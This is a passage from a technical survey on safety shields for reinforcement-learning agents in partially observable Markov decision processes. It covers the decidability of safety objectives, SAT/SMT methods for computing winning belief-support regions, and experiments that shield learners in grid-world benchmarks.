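Plain safety is simpler, partly because if policies can stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to one, some policy can stay safe with probability one. From a losing support, every deterministic policy has a positive probability of entering AVOID within 2ⁿ steps. There are only finitely many ways to act over that many steps, so the smallest of these probabilities is also positive. A randomised policy averages over deterministic ones, so its probability of entering AVOID is at least this minimum.

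With a risk threshold above zero, the exact question is undecidable for safety too. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) points out, however, that this leaves open whether one can approximate the lowest achievable risk. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, this is possible for every POMDP because safety has useful upper and lower bounds.

The lower bound is the smallest probability of a violation within H steps that any policy can achieve. It never decreases as H grows, and it never exceeds the lowest achievable risk over an unlimited run. If it is above the designer's threshold for some H, no shield can meet that threshold. A bound that is below the threshold for one H may still exceed it for a larger H.

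The upper bound comes from plans in which the agent acts freely for H steps, then picks a set of states that is winning for plain safety and follows a safe policy for that set from then on. The total risk of such a plan is at most the probability of a violation in the first H steps plus the probability that the true state lies outside the set. As H grows, the best such plan approaches the optimum, because an almost optimal policy has very little risk remaining after enough steps, and a belief with so little future risk must place nearly all of its remaining safe probability on a winning set.

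The two bounds converge to the true value, so a program can stop once the gap between them is small enough. If the true value equals the threshold exactly, the gap keeps shrinking, but the bounds never establish how the value compares with the threshold. This is why the exact problem can be undecidable even though the approximate one is decidable.

Other ways of measuring performance do not remove the difficulty. Discounting, which gives later rewards less and less weight, always makes approximation possible, but a crash in the distant future then hardly counts. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) considers discounted rewards under conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes that make up a given fraction of the total. Whether an agent can make this average positive is undecidable, even with a single observation.

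### Requirements that never end

Some specifications concern the whole infinite run. A robot may have to return to its charger infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective, or eventually stop making errors for good, a coBüchi objective. Parity objectives combine such requirements and can express all the usual temporal specifications. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger list almost-sure Büchi objectives as EXPTIME-complete and almost-sure coBüchi and parity objectives as undecidable.

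One obstacle is that the agent may need infinite memory. Suppose the noisy fork starts again after every turn, with a new hazard, and the agent must reach the goal infinitely often but crash only finitely often. If it waits for a lead of k readings in round k, it crashes in that round with probability below (3/17)^k. These bounds have a finite sum, about 0.2, so the agent crashes only finitely often with probability one. If the agent has finite memory, its crash risk stays above some fixed positive level in every round, so it crashes infinitely often. *Revelations* describes a small POMDP that works the same way.

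Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, therefore considered only finite-memory policies. Under that restriction, almost-sure parity is EXPTIME-complete and exponential memory is enough. This result is more relevant to shields because every real controller has finite memory. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that limit-sure winning and thresholds remain undecidable even with finite memory.

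### Models that escape the barriers

Undecidability depends on the agent being uncertain for an unlimited time. *Revelations* limits that uncertainty in two ways. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability one, whatever the agent does. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The fork with the exact look is weakly revealing, because every look and every turn reveals the state, but it isn't strongly revealing, because going forward always produces the same observation. The fork with the noisy look is neither weakly nor strongly revealing.

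In strongly revealing models, deciding whether a parity objective can be satisfied almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, and an algorithm can do so using only belief supports. This method also works for Büchi and coBüchi objectives in weakly revealing models, but some more complicated parity objectives are still undecidable there. Checking whether a model is strongly revealing takes polynomial time, while checking whether it is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete. In one family of weakly revealing models with n + 2 states, at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps must pass before the agent can know the state.

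Asadi and colleagues prove that the strong property also makes limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide, and that an algorithm can then approximate the best achievable probability in exponential time. For example, in the variant of the tiger problem with occasional decisive signals, the agent can wait until it is certain, whereas at the noisy fork it can only collect more evidence.

Fijalkow and colleagues instead require that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The support then never grows, so once an agent knows the state, it always will. Both versions of the fork qualify because the hazard doesn't move. For such models, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of reaching the goal to any precision. It explores the beliefs reachable from the initial one and keeps a lower and an upper bound on that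 probability. The difficult cases are loops in which the agent can stay indefinitely. The algorithm relies on the fact that staying either gives the agent more and more information about the hidden state, as looking does at the noisy fork, or leaves it with only finitely many possible beliefs.

In a multi-environment MDP, the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, look for one policy that reaches the goal almost surely in all of them. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) covers a wider class of objectives that includes this one, so the problem is in PSPACE, whereas general POMDPs require exponential time. Once an observation rules out an environment, it stays ruled out. With k environments, the set of remaining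 candidates can therefore shrink at most k − 1 times in a run, even though there are 2^k − 1 possible nonempty sets of candidates.

### What the bounds mean for a given model

All of these results are about classes of models. For one particular POMDP and one threshold, the answer is yes or no, and someone may be able to find it by hand, as with the fork. Similarly, EXPTIME-completeness means that every algorithm takes exponentially long on some models, and the models used to prove this simulate a computer. The number of supports that can occur in a particular model is a better guide to its difficulty. At the fork, that number was eight out of 63. Models with many more supports may still be manageable, since Junges and colleagues report a method that scales to POMDPs with billions of them.

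The bounds can also make a problem look easier than it is, because they are measured in the number of states. A model described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, not counting supports, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may be too slow.

A shield can be safe without the full winning region. If a solver stops early with only some of the winning supports, a shield built from them gives the same guarantee but blocks more actions, provided the agent can satisfy the specification without leaving that set. The EXPTIME lower bound rules out a method that is fast on every model and always finds every winning support.

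The table lists the main questions for general POMDPs, followed by those for the restricted classes.

| Question | Complexity | Memory a policy may need | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety with probability one | EXPTIME-complete | exponential | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Almost-sure reach-avoid | EXPTIME-complete | exponential | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger; Junges and colleagues |
| Almost-sure reach-avoid, memoryless policies only | NP-complete | none | 3SAT argument above |
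| Risk or reward within H steps (H polynomial) | PSPACE-complete | up to H steps of history | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, as reported by Bovy and colleagues |
| Risk below a threshold, no time limit | undecidable, but approximable | finite memory comes arbitrarily close to the optimum | *Decisiveness for countable MDPs*; Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Reaching the goal with probability above a threshold, no time limit | undecidable, even approximately | finite, with no computable bound | Madani, Hanks and Condon, as reported by Fijalkow and colleagues |
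| Reaching the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one | undecidable | can grow without limit as the probability approaches one | Gimbert and Oualhadj, as reported by Asadi and colleagues |
| Almost-sure Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | exponential | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Almost-sure parity | undecidable | can be infinite | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger |
| Almost-sure parity, finite-memory policies only | EXPTIME-complete | exponential | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
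| Almost-sure parity, strongly revealing POMDPs | EXPTIME-complete | exponential | *Revelations* |
| Best probability of reaching the goal, strongly revealing POMDPs | approximable in exponential time | not compared here | Asadi and colleagues |
| Best probability of reaching the goal, next state determined by state, action and observation | approximable | not compared here | Fijalkow and colleagues |
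| Almost-sure reaching, multi-environment MDPs | in PSPACE | at most exponential in the number of environments | *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* |

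## Computing winning regions with SAT and SMT solvers

Despite the exponential lower bound, a method can be fast on many models if it misses some winning supports. Junges and colleagues developed one that searches for memoryless policies, which is an easier problem, and combines the policies it finds into a winning region. Because the search for a memoryless policy is in NP, a program can translate it into a formula over yes-or-no variables. A SAT solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. This can also take exponential time, but solvers handle many large formulas quickly.

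### A formula for one policy

The formula comes from Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. The slightly adapted version by Junges and colleagues has three groups of variables:

- A(z, a) means that the policy plays action a with positive probability after observation z.
- C(s) means that the agent can reach state s under this policy.
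- P(s, j) means that some path of at most j steps leads from s to REACH under this policy.

Each state has one observation, obs(s), and k is the longest path length that the formula considers.

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| C(s), for every s in the starting support | The policy has to win from all of these states |
| A(z, a) for at least one action a, for every z | The agent always has something to do |
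| not C(s), for every s in AVOID | The agent never enters AVOID |
| C(s) and A(obs(s), a) imply C(s′), for every s′ that a can lead to from s | C includes everything the agent can reach |
| C(s) implies P(s, k), for every s outside AVOID and REACH | The agent can always still get to REACH |
| P(s, 0) is false for every s outside REACH | Only goal states are zero steps from the goal |
| For s outside AVOID and REACH and j from 1 to k, P(s, j) is true exactly if, for some a and some s′ that a can lead to from s, A(obs(s), a) and P(s′, j − 1) are true | Path lengths count steps correctly |

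The formula encodes partial observability only through A, which depends on the observation and not on the state, so states with the same observation share the same actions.

The formula contains no probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy wins if and only if every state the agent can reach has a path to the goal. If such paths exist, the agent has a fixed minimum chance of completing one within as many steps as there are states, so the probability of failing n times in a row shrinks to zero as n grows. Without the path constraints, an agent that keeps looking in the corridor forever would satisfy the formula.

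If the solver finds a solution, the policy wins, whatever the value of k. If it finds none, this proves that no memoryless policy wins, but only if k is as large as the number of states. Such a large k makes the formula very long, because the number of clauses can grow with the square of the number of states times k. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small k and raising it.

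The same approach can find policies with a little memory. One way is to make m copies of the POMDP, one for each memory value, and let the agent see and change the value. A memoryless policy for the enlarged model then corresponds to a policy with m memory values for the original.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on grids where a robot has to reach a goal without entering a trap, a task that takes two memory values. On a grid with 3,573 states, the SAT solver Minisat took 0.6 seconds, while a program that explicitly builds the game over supports took 129 seconds. With 4,189 states, the explicit program had not finished after 30 minutes, whereas Minisat solved a model with 39,273 states in about 19. These times do not include writing the formulas. They chose k by inspecting each model.

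This one-shot approach has two drawbacks for a shield. The designer must guess k and the number of memory values, and the approach produces only one policy from one starting support. A shield that allowed only that policy's actions would block many other safe actions.

### The cheese maze

Junges and colleagues explain their remedy with the cheese maze, an old test problem for POMDPs. It has eleven cells:

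| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |

The agent moves between adjacent cells and observes only which directions it can move in. It has to reach cell 10 and never enter 9 or 11. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, and so do cells 6, 7 and 8, which are each open to the north and south.

Suppose the agent knows that it is in 6 or 8. Going south would be a mistake in both cells, so it has to go north, which takes it to 1 or 5. It can then walk to 3 and go south through 7 to the goal. But 7 looks the same as 6 and 8, so a memoryless policy that went north at the start would go north again in 7 and never reach the goal. Choosing randomly between north and south doesn't help, because the agent might then go south at the start, so no memoryless policy wins from the support {6, 8}.

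However, a memoryless policy does win from 1 and 5. The agent goes east in 1, west in 5, and south in 3 and 7. In 2 and 4, where its observation doesn't show which way the middle is, it chooses east or west at random. It may walk back and forth for a while, but it reaches 3 with probability one and never visits 6 or 8.

Once the solver has found this policy, the algorithm adds a new action to the POMDP, called a shortcut, that means "follow this policy from now on". The shortcut leads straight to the goal from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, where the policy wins, and to an AVOID state from anywhere else. In the enlarged POMDP, a memoryless policy wins from {6, 8} by going north and then taking the shortcut. The same policy also wins from {6, 7, 8}, because going north from 7 leads to 3, where the shortcut works too. To carry out this policy in the real maze, the agent has to remember one bit, which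 records whether it has switched to the first policy.

Adding a shortcut never turns a losing support into a winning one. A single policy wins from every state in which the shortcut leads to the goal, so an agent that knows only that it is in one of those states can follow that policy. Each policy therefore needs its own shortcut. At the fork, one policy wins from {F-left} by turning right and another from {F-right} by turning left, so a shortcut that combined them would wrongly make {F-left, F-right} a winning support.

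### Growing the region

Each solution gives more than one winning support. The same policy wins from every state for which C is true, so for each observation, the set of all such states with that observation is a winning support. The algorithm uses this to build up the region:

1. Store the REACH states, grouped by observation, as the first winning supports.
2. Call the solver to find a memoryless policy that wins from at least one support not yet in the region.
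3. Store the new winning supports and add a shortcut for the policy.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the solver proves that there is no such policy.

Step 2 replaces the fixed starting support with a constraint that requires progress. For at least one observation, the set of states where C is true must be nonempty and not a subset of any set already stored for that observation. After the first policy in the cheese maze, the stored set for the north-south observation is {7}, so a new set for that observation must contain 6 or 8.

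At the fork with the exact look, two rounds can be enough. The first policy might cover only the case where the hazard is on the left, by going forward and turning right. The second policy looks first, then takes the shortcut to the first policy if it observes "left", or goes forward and turns left if it observes "right".

A shield built from an incomplete region needs more than a collection of winning supports. {F-left} is winning, for example, but a region that contained nothing else would block the right turn, because {*goal*} lies outside it. Junges and colleagues define two properties that a usable region may have:

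- A region is *deadlock-free* if every support in it has an action that cannot lead out of the region.
- A region is *productive* if, from every support in it, some finite path leads to a support consisting only of REACH states, using only actions that cannot lead out of the region.

If a region is deadlock-free and contains no AVOID state, the agent can stay safe and never gets stuck. The three corridor supports {C-left, C-right}, {C-left} and {C-right} form such a region, in which the agent can look forever. This region is not productive, because going forward leads out of it. Reach-avoid specifications need a productive region of winning supports. Junges and colleagues prove that their algorithm has found such a region after every round, so a designer can stop it at any time and still get a correct shield for the supports found so far.

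### Unlimited path lengths and faster rounds

To avoid guessing k, Junges and colleagues replace the variables P(s, j) with one real number R(s) for each state, its rank. The path constraints then become a single condition for every state s outside AVOID and REACH:

If C(s) is true, then there is an action a such that A(obs(s), a) is true and a can lead from s to some s′ with R(s) > R(s′).

From every reachable state, the agent can therefore move to one with a lower rank. Ranks can't keep falling among finitely many states, so the path must end in REACH. The formula's size doesn't depend on the path's length. Checking it requires an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to constraints such as the comparisons between numbers used here.

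Adding shortcuts to the POMDP would mean writing a new formula in every round. A better version puts them into the formula itself, with three more groups of variables. F(z) means that after observation z, the agent plays one more action and then switches to an earlier policy. D(s) means that it can be in state s when it switches, and I(z) is the number of the stored set whose policy it then follows. Two constraints connect them:

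C(s), A(obs(s), a) and F(obs(s)) imply D(s′), for every s′ that a can lead to from s.

D(s) implies that the stored set numbered I(obs(s)) contains s.

The index depends only on the observation, because an agent that can't tell two states apart has to follow the same policy in both. If the agent switches to an earlier policy, the formula doesn't require the rank to fall, because that policy is already known to win.

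This version also finds policies that the explicit shortcuts miss, because the agent can now act first and switch afterwards even if its observation stays the same. In the earlier example with the hidden loops, the first round finds the support from which "exit" is safe, the second finds the support one tick earlier, and so on. With eight loops, the algorithm would need almost ten million rounds to cover every case, so the worst case is still as bad as the complexity results imply.

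Junges and colleagues speed up the rounds in three further ways. Before storing a new policy, they fix the actions it has chosen and have the solver search for more states from which the policy wins, so each round adds a larger set of states. They keep the solver running between rounds and replace only the constraints that have changed. They also run a polynomial-time graph search that extends the winning region without the solver.

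The graph search first treats the agent as if it could see the state. A state is lost if no policy can stay out of AVOID from there, and it counts as won if every policy reaches REACH almost surely from there. The search then checks, for each observation, whether the agent can win knowing only that observation. It looks for one action that, from every state with that observation, leads only to supports already in the region. In the cheese maze, this step finds {6, 7, 8} as soon as the first policy is in place, because going north leads to 1, 3 or 5, which the agent can tell apart.

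### What the method can miss

The algorithm adds a support to the region only when it has a policy that wins from that support, so the region never contains a losing support. But the algorithm can stop before it has found every winning support. Suppose an agent has to press button X and then button Y to open a door, and pressing them in the wrong order sets off an alarm it must avoid. After each correct pair, the door opens half the time; otherwise the agent has to start again with X. The agent sees nothing until the door opens.

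The agent can win by alternating between X and Y, but a memoryless policy can't do this because the situations before X and before Y look the same. Shortcuts don't help either, since pressing X leads only to the situation before Y, and pressing Y may lead back to the situation before X. Neither situation is in the winning region yet, so the agent has no earlier policy to switch to, and the algorithm stops with only the open door in the region.

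With the switching variables, the algorithm can miss only winning supports that lie in loops like this one. If some action leads only to supports already in the region, the solver can find a policy that takes that action and then switches. Two copies of the POMDP, one for each memory value, would fix the button example. In general, enough memory makes the method complete, but the number of memory values needed can be exponential in the number of states, and the formula grows with it.

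One could instead start with all supports and remove the losing ones, as the backward calculation for games does. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* uses this approach for multi-environment MDPs. Junges and colleagues avoid it because removing a support requires a proof that no policy wins from it, whereas adding one requires only a single winning policy, often a simple one.

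### Decision diagrams over supports

As an alternative, Junges and colleagues construct the belief-support MDP, in which each state is a support and the observations are random. They pass a description of it to Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic systems, which stores the MDP as a decision diagram and solves it with standard MDP methods.

The description uses one bit for each POMDP state to record whether the support contains that state. Each step of the agent becomes two steps in the MDP. The first picks an observation that can follow the action, with an arbitrary positive probability. The second updates all the bits at once, setting a bit if its state has that observation and the action can lead to that state from the old support. This keeps the description short, but the decision diagram that Storm builds from it can be exponentially large.

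The belief-support MDP is correct for avoiding AVOID, but it can overstate the chance of reaching a goal. Suppose an agent is in a room with one door, which is either real but jams half the time or a dummy that never opens. A push either takes the agent outside or leaves the support unchanged. In the belief-support MDP, each push has a positive probability of success, so the agent gets out almost surely, but in the POMDP it stays inside forever if the door is a dummy. *Revelations* gives a counterexample with a single action, in which a support is reached almost surely in the belief-support MDP but not in the POMDP.

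An exact method for POMDPs therefore needs pairs of a support and a true state, as in the games with an adversarial environment. The path condition for productive regions has the same weakness, since the room and the outside together satisfy it. This is why a reach-avoid shield needs a region that is both productive and winning. The SAT method avoids this problem because it assigns ranks to states, and no path leads out from the state with the dummy door.

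### The 2021 experiments

Junges and colleagues compared the methods on two sizes of each of six kinds of grid world. They used one core of a MacBook Pro, 6 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit. The table gives results for eight of the twelve models, with times in seconds.

| Model | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Iterative method, full run | Iterative method, until the start is covered | One-shot, best settings | Decision diagrams |
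|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | timeout | timeout |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 | 2 | under 1 | out of memory |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | timeout |
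| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | timeout |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 | 11 | 8 | timeout |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | out of memory |

In Rocks, a robot has to deliver a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one, and it can tell them apart only from an adjacent cell. The rover in Refuel has to cross the grid on a limited battery, with noisy information about its position and charge. In Avoid, a robot keeps its distance from patrols that move at uncertain speeds.

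The numbers of supports are less impressive than they look because they include every set of states that share an observation, whether or not the agent could ever have that support. The figure for Rocks(6) is almost exactly 2⁸⁶, the number of subsets of a set of 86 states. If those states share an observation and one policy wins from all of them, storing that one set covers nearly the whole winning region.

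The number of rounds matters too. Rocks(6) took 284 rounds and 13,650 solver calls, while Avoid(7,4), which has 16 times as many states, took four rounds and 1,027 calls.

In Refuel(7,7), only about three in a trillion supports were winning. This fraction doesn't show how restrictive the shield is, because many of the other supports may never occur in a run that starts inside the region.

The one-shot method searches for a single policy from the start, so its times are comparable with those in the previous column. With the best settings for each model, it was faster on Evade and Intercept but slower on Avoid and much slower on Obstacle(8), where the policy needed five memory values. Junges and colleagues found these settings by hand, and the times don't include that search. With two memory values and k = 30 for every model, the one-shot method solved only four of the twelve models.

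Computing a permissive shield usually requires running the iterative method to completion. In Avoid(7,4), the method took 40 seconds to find a winning region that included the initial belief support, and that region contained about 7 × 10¹⁰ belief supports. The final region took 745 seconds and was four million times as large.

The decision diagrams finished on three of the twelve models. Junges and colleagues report that the regions found by the iterative method matched the maximal ones on their benchmarks. This is good evidence for the models on which both methods finished, since the belief-support MDP can overestimate the winning region but never underestimate it. It is little evidence about the models on which the decision diagrams failed.

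### Later methods

Later work has found faster methods for special cases. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) includes 17 models with no winning policy. A SAT-based method timed out on all of them, but at least one of the specialised algorithms solved each model, often within a second. On a Frogger game with 15 possible environments, the specialised algorithms took at most 0.2 seconds, compared with 744 seconds for a belief-based method. The SAT-based method works by finding policies, so models without a winning policy are a hard test for it, and these results don't show how the methods compare when there is a large winning region to find.

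The most recent related method, from *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026), covers all specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements on infinite runs. It first finds the parts of the model in which an agent that sees the state could satisfy the specification forever. It then considers only supports that overlap these parts and checks pairs of states and supports, which avoids the error with the dummy door. On models of up to 43,200 states, the method took at most 191 seconds on a single processor thread.

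Zhou and colleagues use the winning supports to plan for a high probability of success, not to build a shield. In one of their examples, the agent assigns 80% probability to being in a state from which it can win and 20% to being in one from which it can't. It then follows the winning policy for the first state and succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

For this purpose, Zhou and colleagues need only the supports in which the agent can stay and satisfy the specification, not all those from which it can reach them. In a reach-avoid task that ends at the goal, these supports are little more than the goal itself, while a shield also needs the supports along the way. Zhou and colleagues borrow a rock-collecting model from the 2021 experiments, and one of their two tasks for it closely resembles the original. But they compute only this smaller set of supports and don't run the SAT-based method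 for comparison, so their times don't show whether their method would compute a shield's region faster.

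## Shielding a learner: guarantees and experiments

Once a solver has found a winning region, a learner can train inside it. In their 2023 AAAI paper on the estimator and the shield, Carr and colleagues combined the regions from the SAT-based method with five standard learning algorithms. They proved guarantees for the combination and reported how it affects learning.

### One step of training

The designer computes the winning region once, before training starts. Each step of training then runs as follows:

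1. The estimator updates the support, using the last action and the new observation.
2. The shield works out which of the available actions are allowed in this support.
3. A mask removes the other actions from the output of the learner's neural network.
4. The learner picks one of the remaining actions, receives a reward, and later uses it to adjust the network.

If the network outputs a probability for each action, the mask sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. At the fork with the exact look, an untrained network might start with 0.3 on "look" and 0.7 on "forward". The shield blocks "forward" when the support is {C-left, C-right}, so the agent looks with probability 1. If it reads "left", the support becomes {C-left}, where the shield allows both actions and the network's own probabilities apply. Some learners instead estimate the return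 of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. For them, the mask restricts both this choice and random exploration to allowed actions.

The experiments test the shield both with and without the support as an extra input to the network.

### What the theorems guarantee

A policy is admissible if, after every history, it gives positive probability only to actions that the shield allows. Carr and colleagues state that if a specification only names states to avoid, every admissible policy is winning, which here means that it never enters AVOID. The proof is the same as for the game over supports.

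The theorem makes no assumption about how the policy chooses actions, so it covers untrained and badly trained networks. The policy may even change between steps of an episode, because the argument proceeds one step at a time. The guarantee therefore holds throughout training, not just for the final policy.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent always has an allowed action, because the definition of a shield limits which actions it may allow but doesn't require it to allow any. A shield that blocks every action therefore satisfies the theorem trivially. Carr and colleagues warn that shields for avoid specifications can block all actions in this way. This may be acceptable for a robot that can switch itself off, but not for an aircraft.

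In a deadlock-free region, every support has an action that cannot lead out of the region. If the shield allows all such actions, runs cannot get stuck. Every productive region is also deadlock-free, because a run that reaches the goal stays there, so Carr and colleagues use reach-avoid shields built from productive regions.

### Fairness

The theorem for reach-avoid shields also requires fairness, because an admissible policy can keep looking down the corridor forever. Junges and colleagues call a policy fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often at every support that occurs infinitely often in a run. According to the theorem, every fair and admissible policy avoids AVOID and reaches REACH with probability one.

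Taken literally, this definition is slightly too weak. Suppose a lock switches between two positions at every step, and the agent doesn't know which position it starts in. The left lever can open the door only in position 1 and the right lever only in position 2, and either lever jams half the time. After a failed pull, both positions are still possible, so the support never changes. An agent that alternates between the levers, starting with the left, pulls each one infinitely often. But if the lock starts in position 2, the agent pulls the wrong lever every time and never opens the door.

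An agent that picks a lever at random gets out almost surely. Its policy takes every allowed action with positive probability, which is Carr and colleagues' example of a fair policy. If that probability never falls below some fixed minimum, the theorem holds for a shield built from the full winning region. From any state in a winning support, some sequence of allowed actions has a positive probability of reaching the goal, because otherwise no policy could win from there. There are finitely many pairs of a support and a state, so, as with memoryless policies, the agent always has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. The probability that it never arrives is therefore zero.

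Learners usually satisfy this condition while they explore. They may stop satisfying it later, when training has pushed some action probabilities towards zero or when the designer deploys the network so that it always takes its highest-rated action. Such an agent remains safe but may loop without making progress.

The theorem does not limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose an agent at the fork with the exact look has located the hazard and goes forward with probability 0.01 at each step. It needs 102 steps on average to reach the goal, counting the first look and the final turn. If episodes end after 100 steps, the agent fails to arrive in about 37% of them. Carr and colleagues mention that one can also compute shields for a fixed number of steps or a limited cost, which guarantee arrival in finite time.

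### What the partial model has to get right

Carr and colleagues consider two ways the partial model's list of possible transitions may relate to the true list. P denotes the true transition probabilities, and P′ denotes those in the partial model.

| Specification | Condition, for all states s and s′ and all actions a | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | P(s′ \| s, a) > 0 if and only if P′(s′ \| s, a) > 0 | The partial model contains exactly the true transitions |
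| Avoid only | P(s′ \| s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ \| s, a) > 0 | The partial model contains every true transition and possibly others |

The 2023 paper's formula for the second condition is correct, but the sentence introducing the theorem reverses it, requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in reality. In the 2025 follow-up by Carr and colleagues, the sentence is correct and the formula is reversed.

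A three-state example shows why the direction matters. A robot on a ledge is either at the inner end, where it starts, or at the edge, and its sensor gives the same reading in both places. The third state, *fallen*, is the one to avoid.

| State | Action | Next state in the partial model | Next state in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner | wait | inner | inner with probability 0.9, edge with 0.1 |
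| inner | step | edge | edge |
| edge | wait | edge | edge |
| edge | step | *fallen* | *fallen* |

The partial model omits one transition, in which a waiting robot sometimes rolls to the edge. A shield computed from this model allows both actions in {inner} and only "wait" in {edge}. If the robot waits, the estimator still returns {inner}, so the shield allows a step. That step sends the robot off the ledge with probability 0.1 after one wait and about 0.65 after ten. The sensor readings never reveal the error because they are the same in both places.

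Every transition in this partial model exists in reality, so the model satisfies the reversed condition. The shield is still unsafe. If the missing transition is added, waiting leads from {inner} to {inner, edge}, and the shield blocks "step" from then on.

If the robot could see its position, the same omission would do no harm, because the robot would see when it reached the edge and the shield would block the next step. When the agent has to rely on its history, one wrong transition can distort the support for the rest of the run.

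Extra transitions in the model only make an avoid shield more restrictive, but for a reach-avoid specification they can also create a path to the goal that exists only in the model. Suppose that in the room with a single door, the model allows the door to open but the real door never does. The computed region contains the room, so the shield lets the agent push the door forever. The agent stays safe because the avoid half of the guarantee still holds, but it never leaves the room.

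Both theorems assume that the two models differ only in their transition probabilities and rewards, so the starting states and possible observations must also be correct. Suppose a designer computes a shield for the fork with the exact look, but the real sensor is the noisy one. After one reading of "left", the estimator returns {C-left}. The shield then allows "forward" and, at the fork, only the right turn, so an agent that goes forward after one look crashes with probability 0.15. If the agent looks again and reads "right", the update leaves an empty support, which proves that the model is wrong. A designer can program the agent to stop when this happens, but an agent that goes forward after one look never gets this warning.

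### Six environments and five learners

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six of the grid worlds from the 2021 experiments.

| Environment | Task | States | Rewards | Maximum steps per episode | Shield computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone | 331 | +10 for a valuable rock, +10 for delivering it, −10 for a dangerous rock | 100 | 19 s |
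| Refuel | cross the grid on a limited battery | 270 | +10 at the far corner | 100 | 6 s |
| Evade | reach a door while a faster robot gives chase | 4,232 | +10 at the door | 350 | 142 s |
| Avoid | reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | 5,976 | +1,000 at the goal, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step | 100 | 167 s |
| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | +1,000 for catching it, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per move | 100 | 116 s |
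| Obstacle | leave a maze with traps, starting from an unknown cell | 37 | +1,000 at the exit, −1,000 in a trap, −1 per move | 100 | 2 s |

Most of these rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent has to do many things right before it receives anything positive.

The learning algorithms date from 1992 to 2019. REINFORCE and PPO directly adjust the network's action probabilities to favour actions that led to high returns. DQN and its variant DDQN estimate the return of each action. SAC combines both ideas and also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. The version used here has a recurrent memory. Most of the published results use REINFORCE. Carr and colleagues trained the REINFORCE agents for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. At regular intervals, they measured the average return over 10 evaluation episodes.

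They used a software library's default settings almost throughout and did not tune them for each environment. They also don't say how many separate training runs they did, so some of the smaller differences between learning curves may be due to chance.

### Violations and returns

The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. Since an agent can violate the specification at most once per episode, the largest possible number for training is 5,000.

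| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in about 63% of its training episodes. If the second column also covers 5,000 episodes, the trained agent still violated it in about 20%. The zeros follow from the theorem if the software is correct, because the shield and the simulated environment use the same model. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the model is wrong.

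These counts do not separate agents that receive the support from agents that don't. Carr and colleagues compare the returns of all four combinations, mostly with learning curves. Their main observations follow.

| Setting | Violations | Returns with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| No help | yes | Often poor. On Avoid, the agent settled at about −100, while the best possible return is 991 |
| Estimator only | yes | Faster learning than with no help on Avoid and Obstacle |
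| Shield only | none | Better than without the shield, but on Obstacle the agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn what its observations implied |
| Estimator and shield | none | Fast learning on Obstacle, since the agent didn't have to work out the possible states by itself |

On Avoid, the agent with no help learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never visit. It was safe there and lost only one point per step, but it never moved towards the goal.

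Partial observability accounts for much of the difficulty. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every environment, even without a shield.

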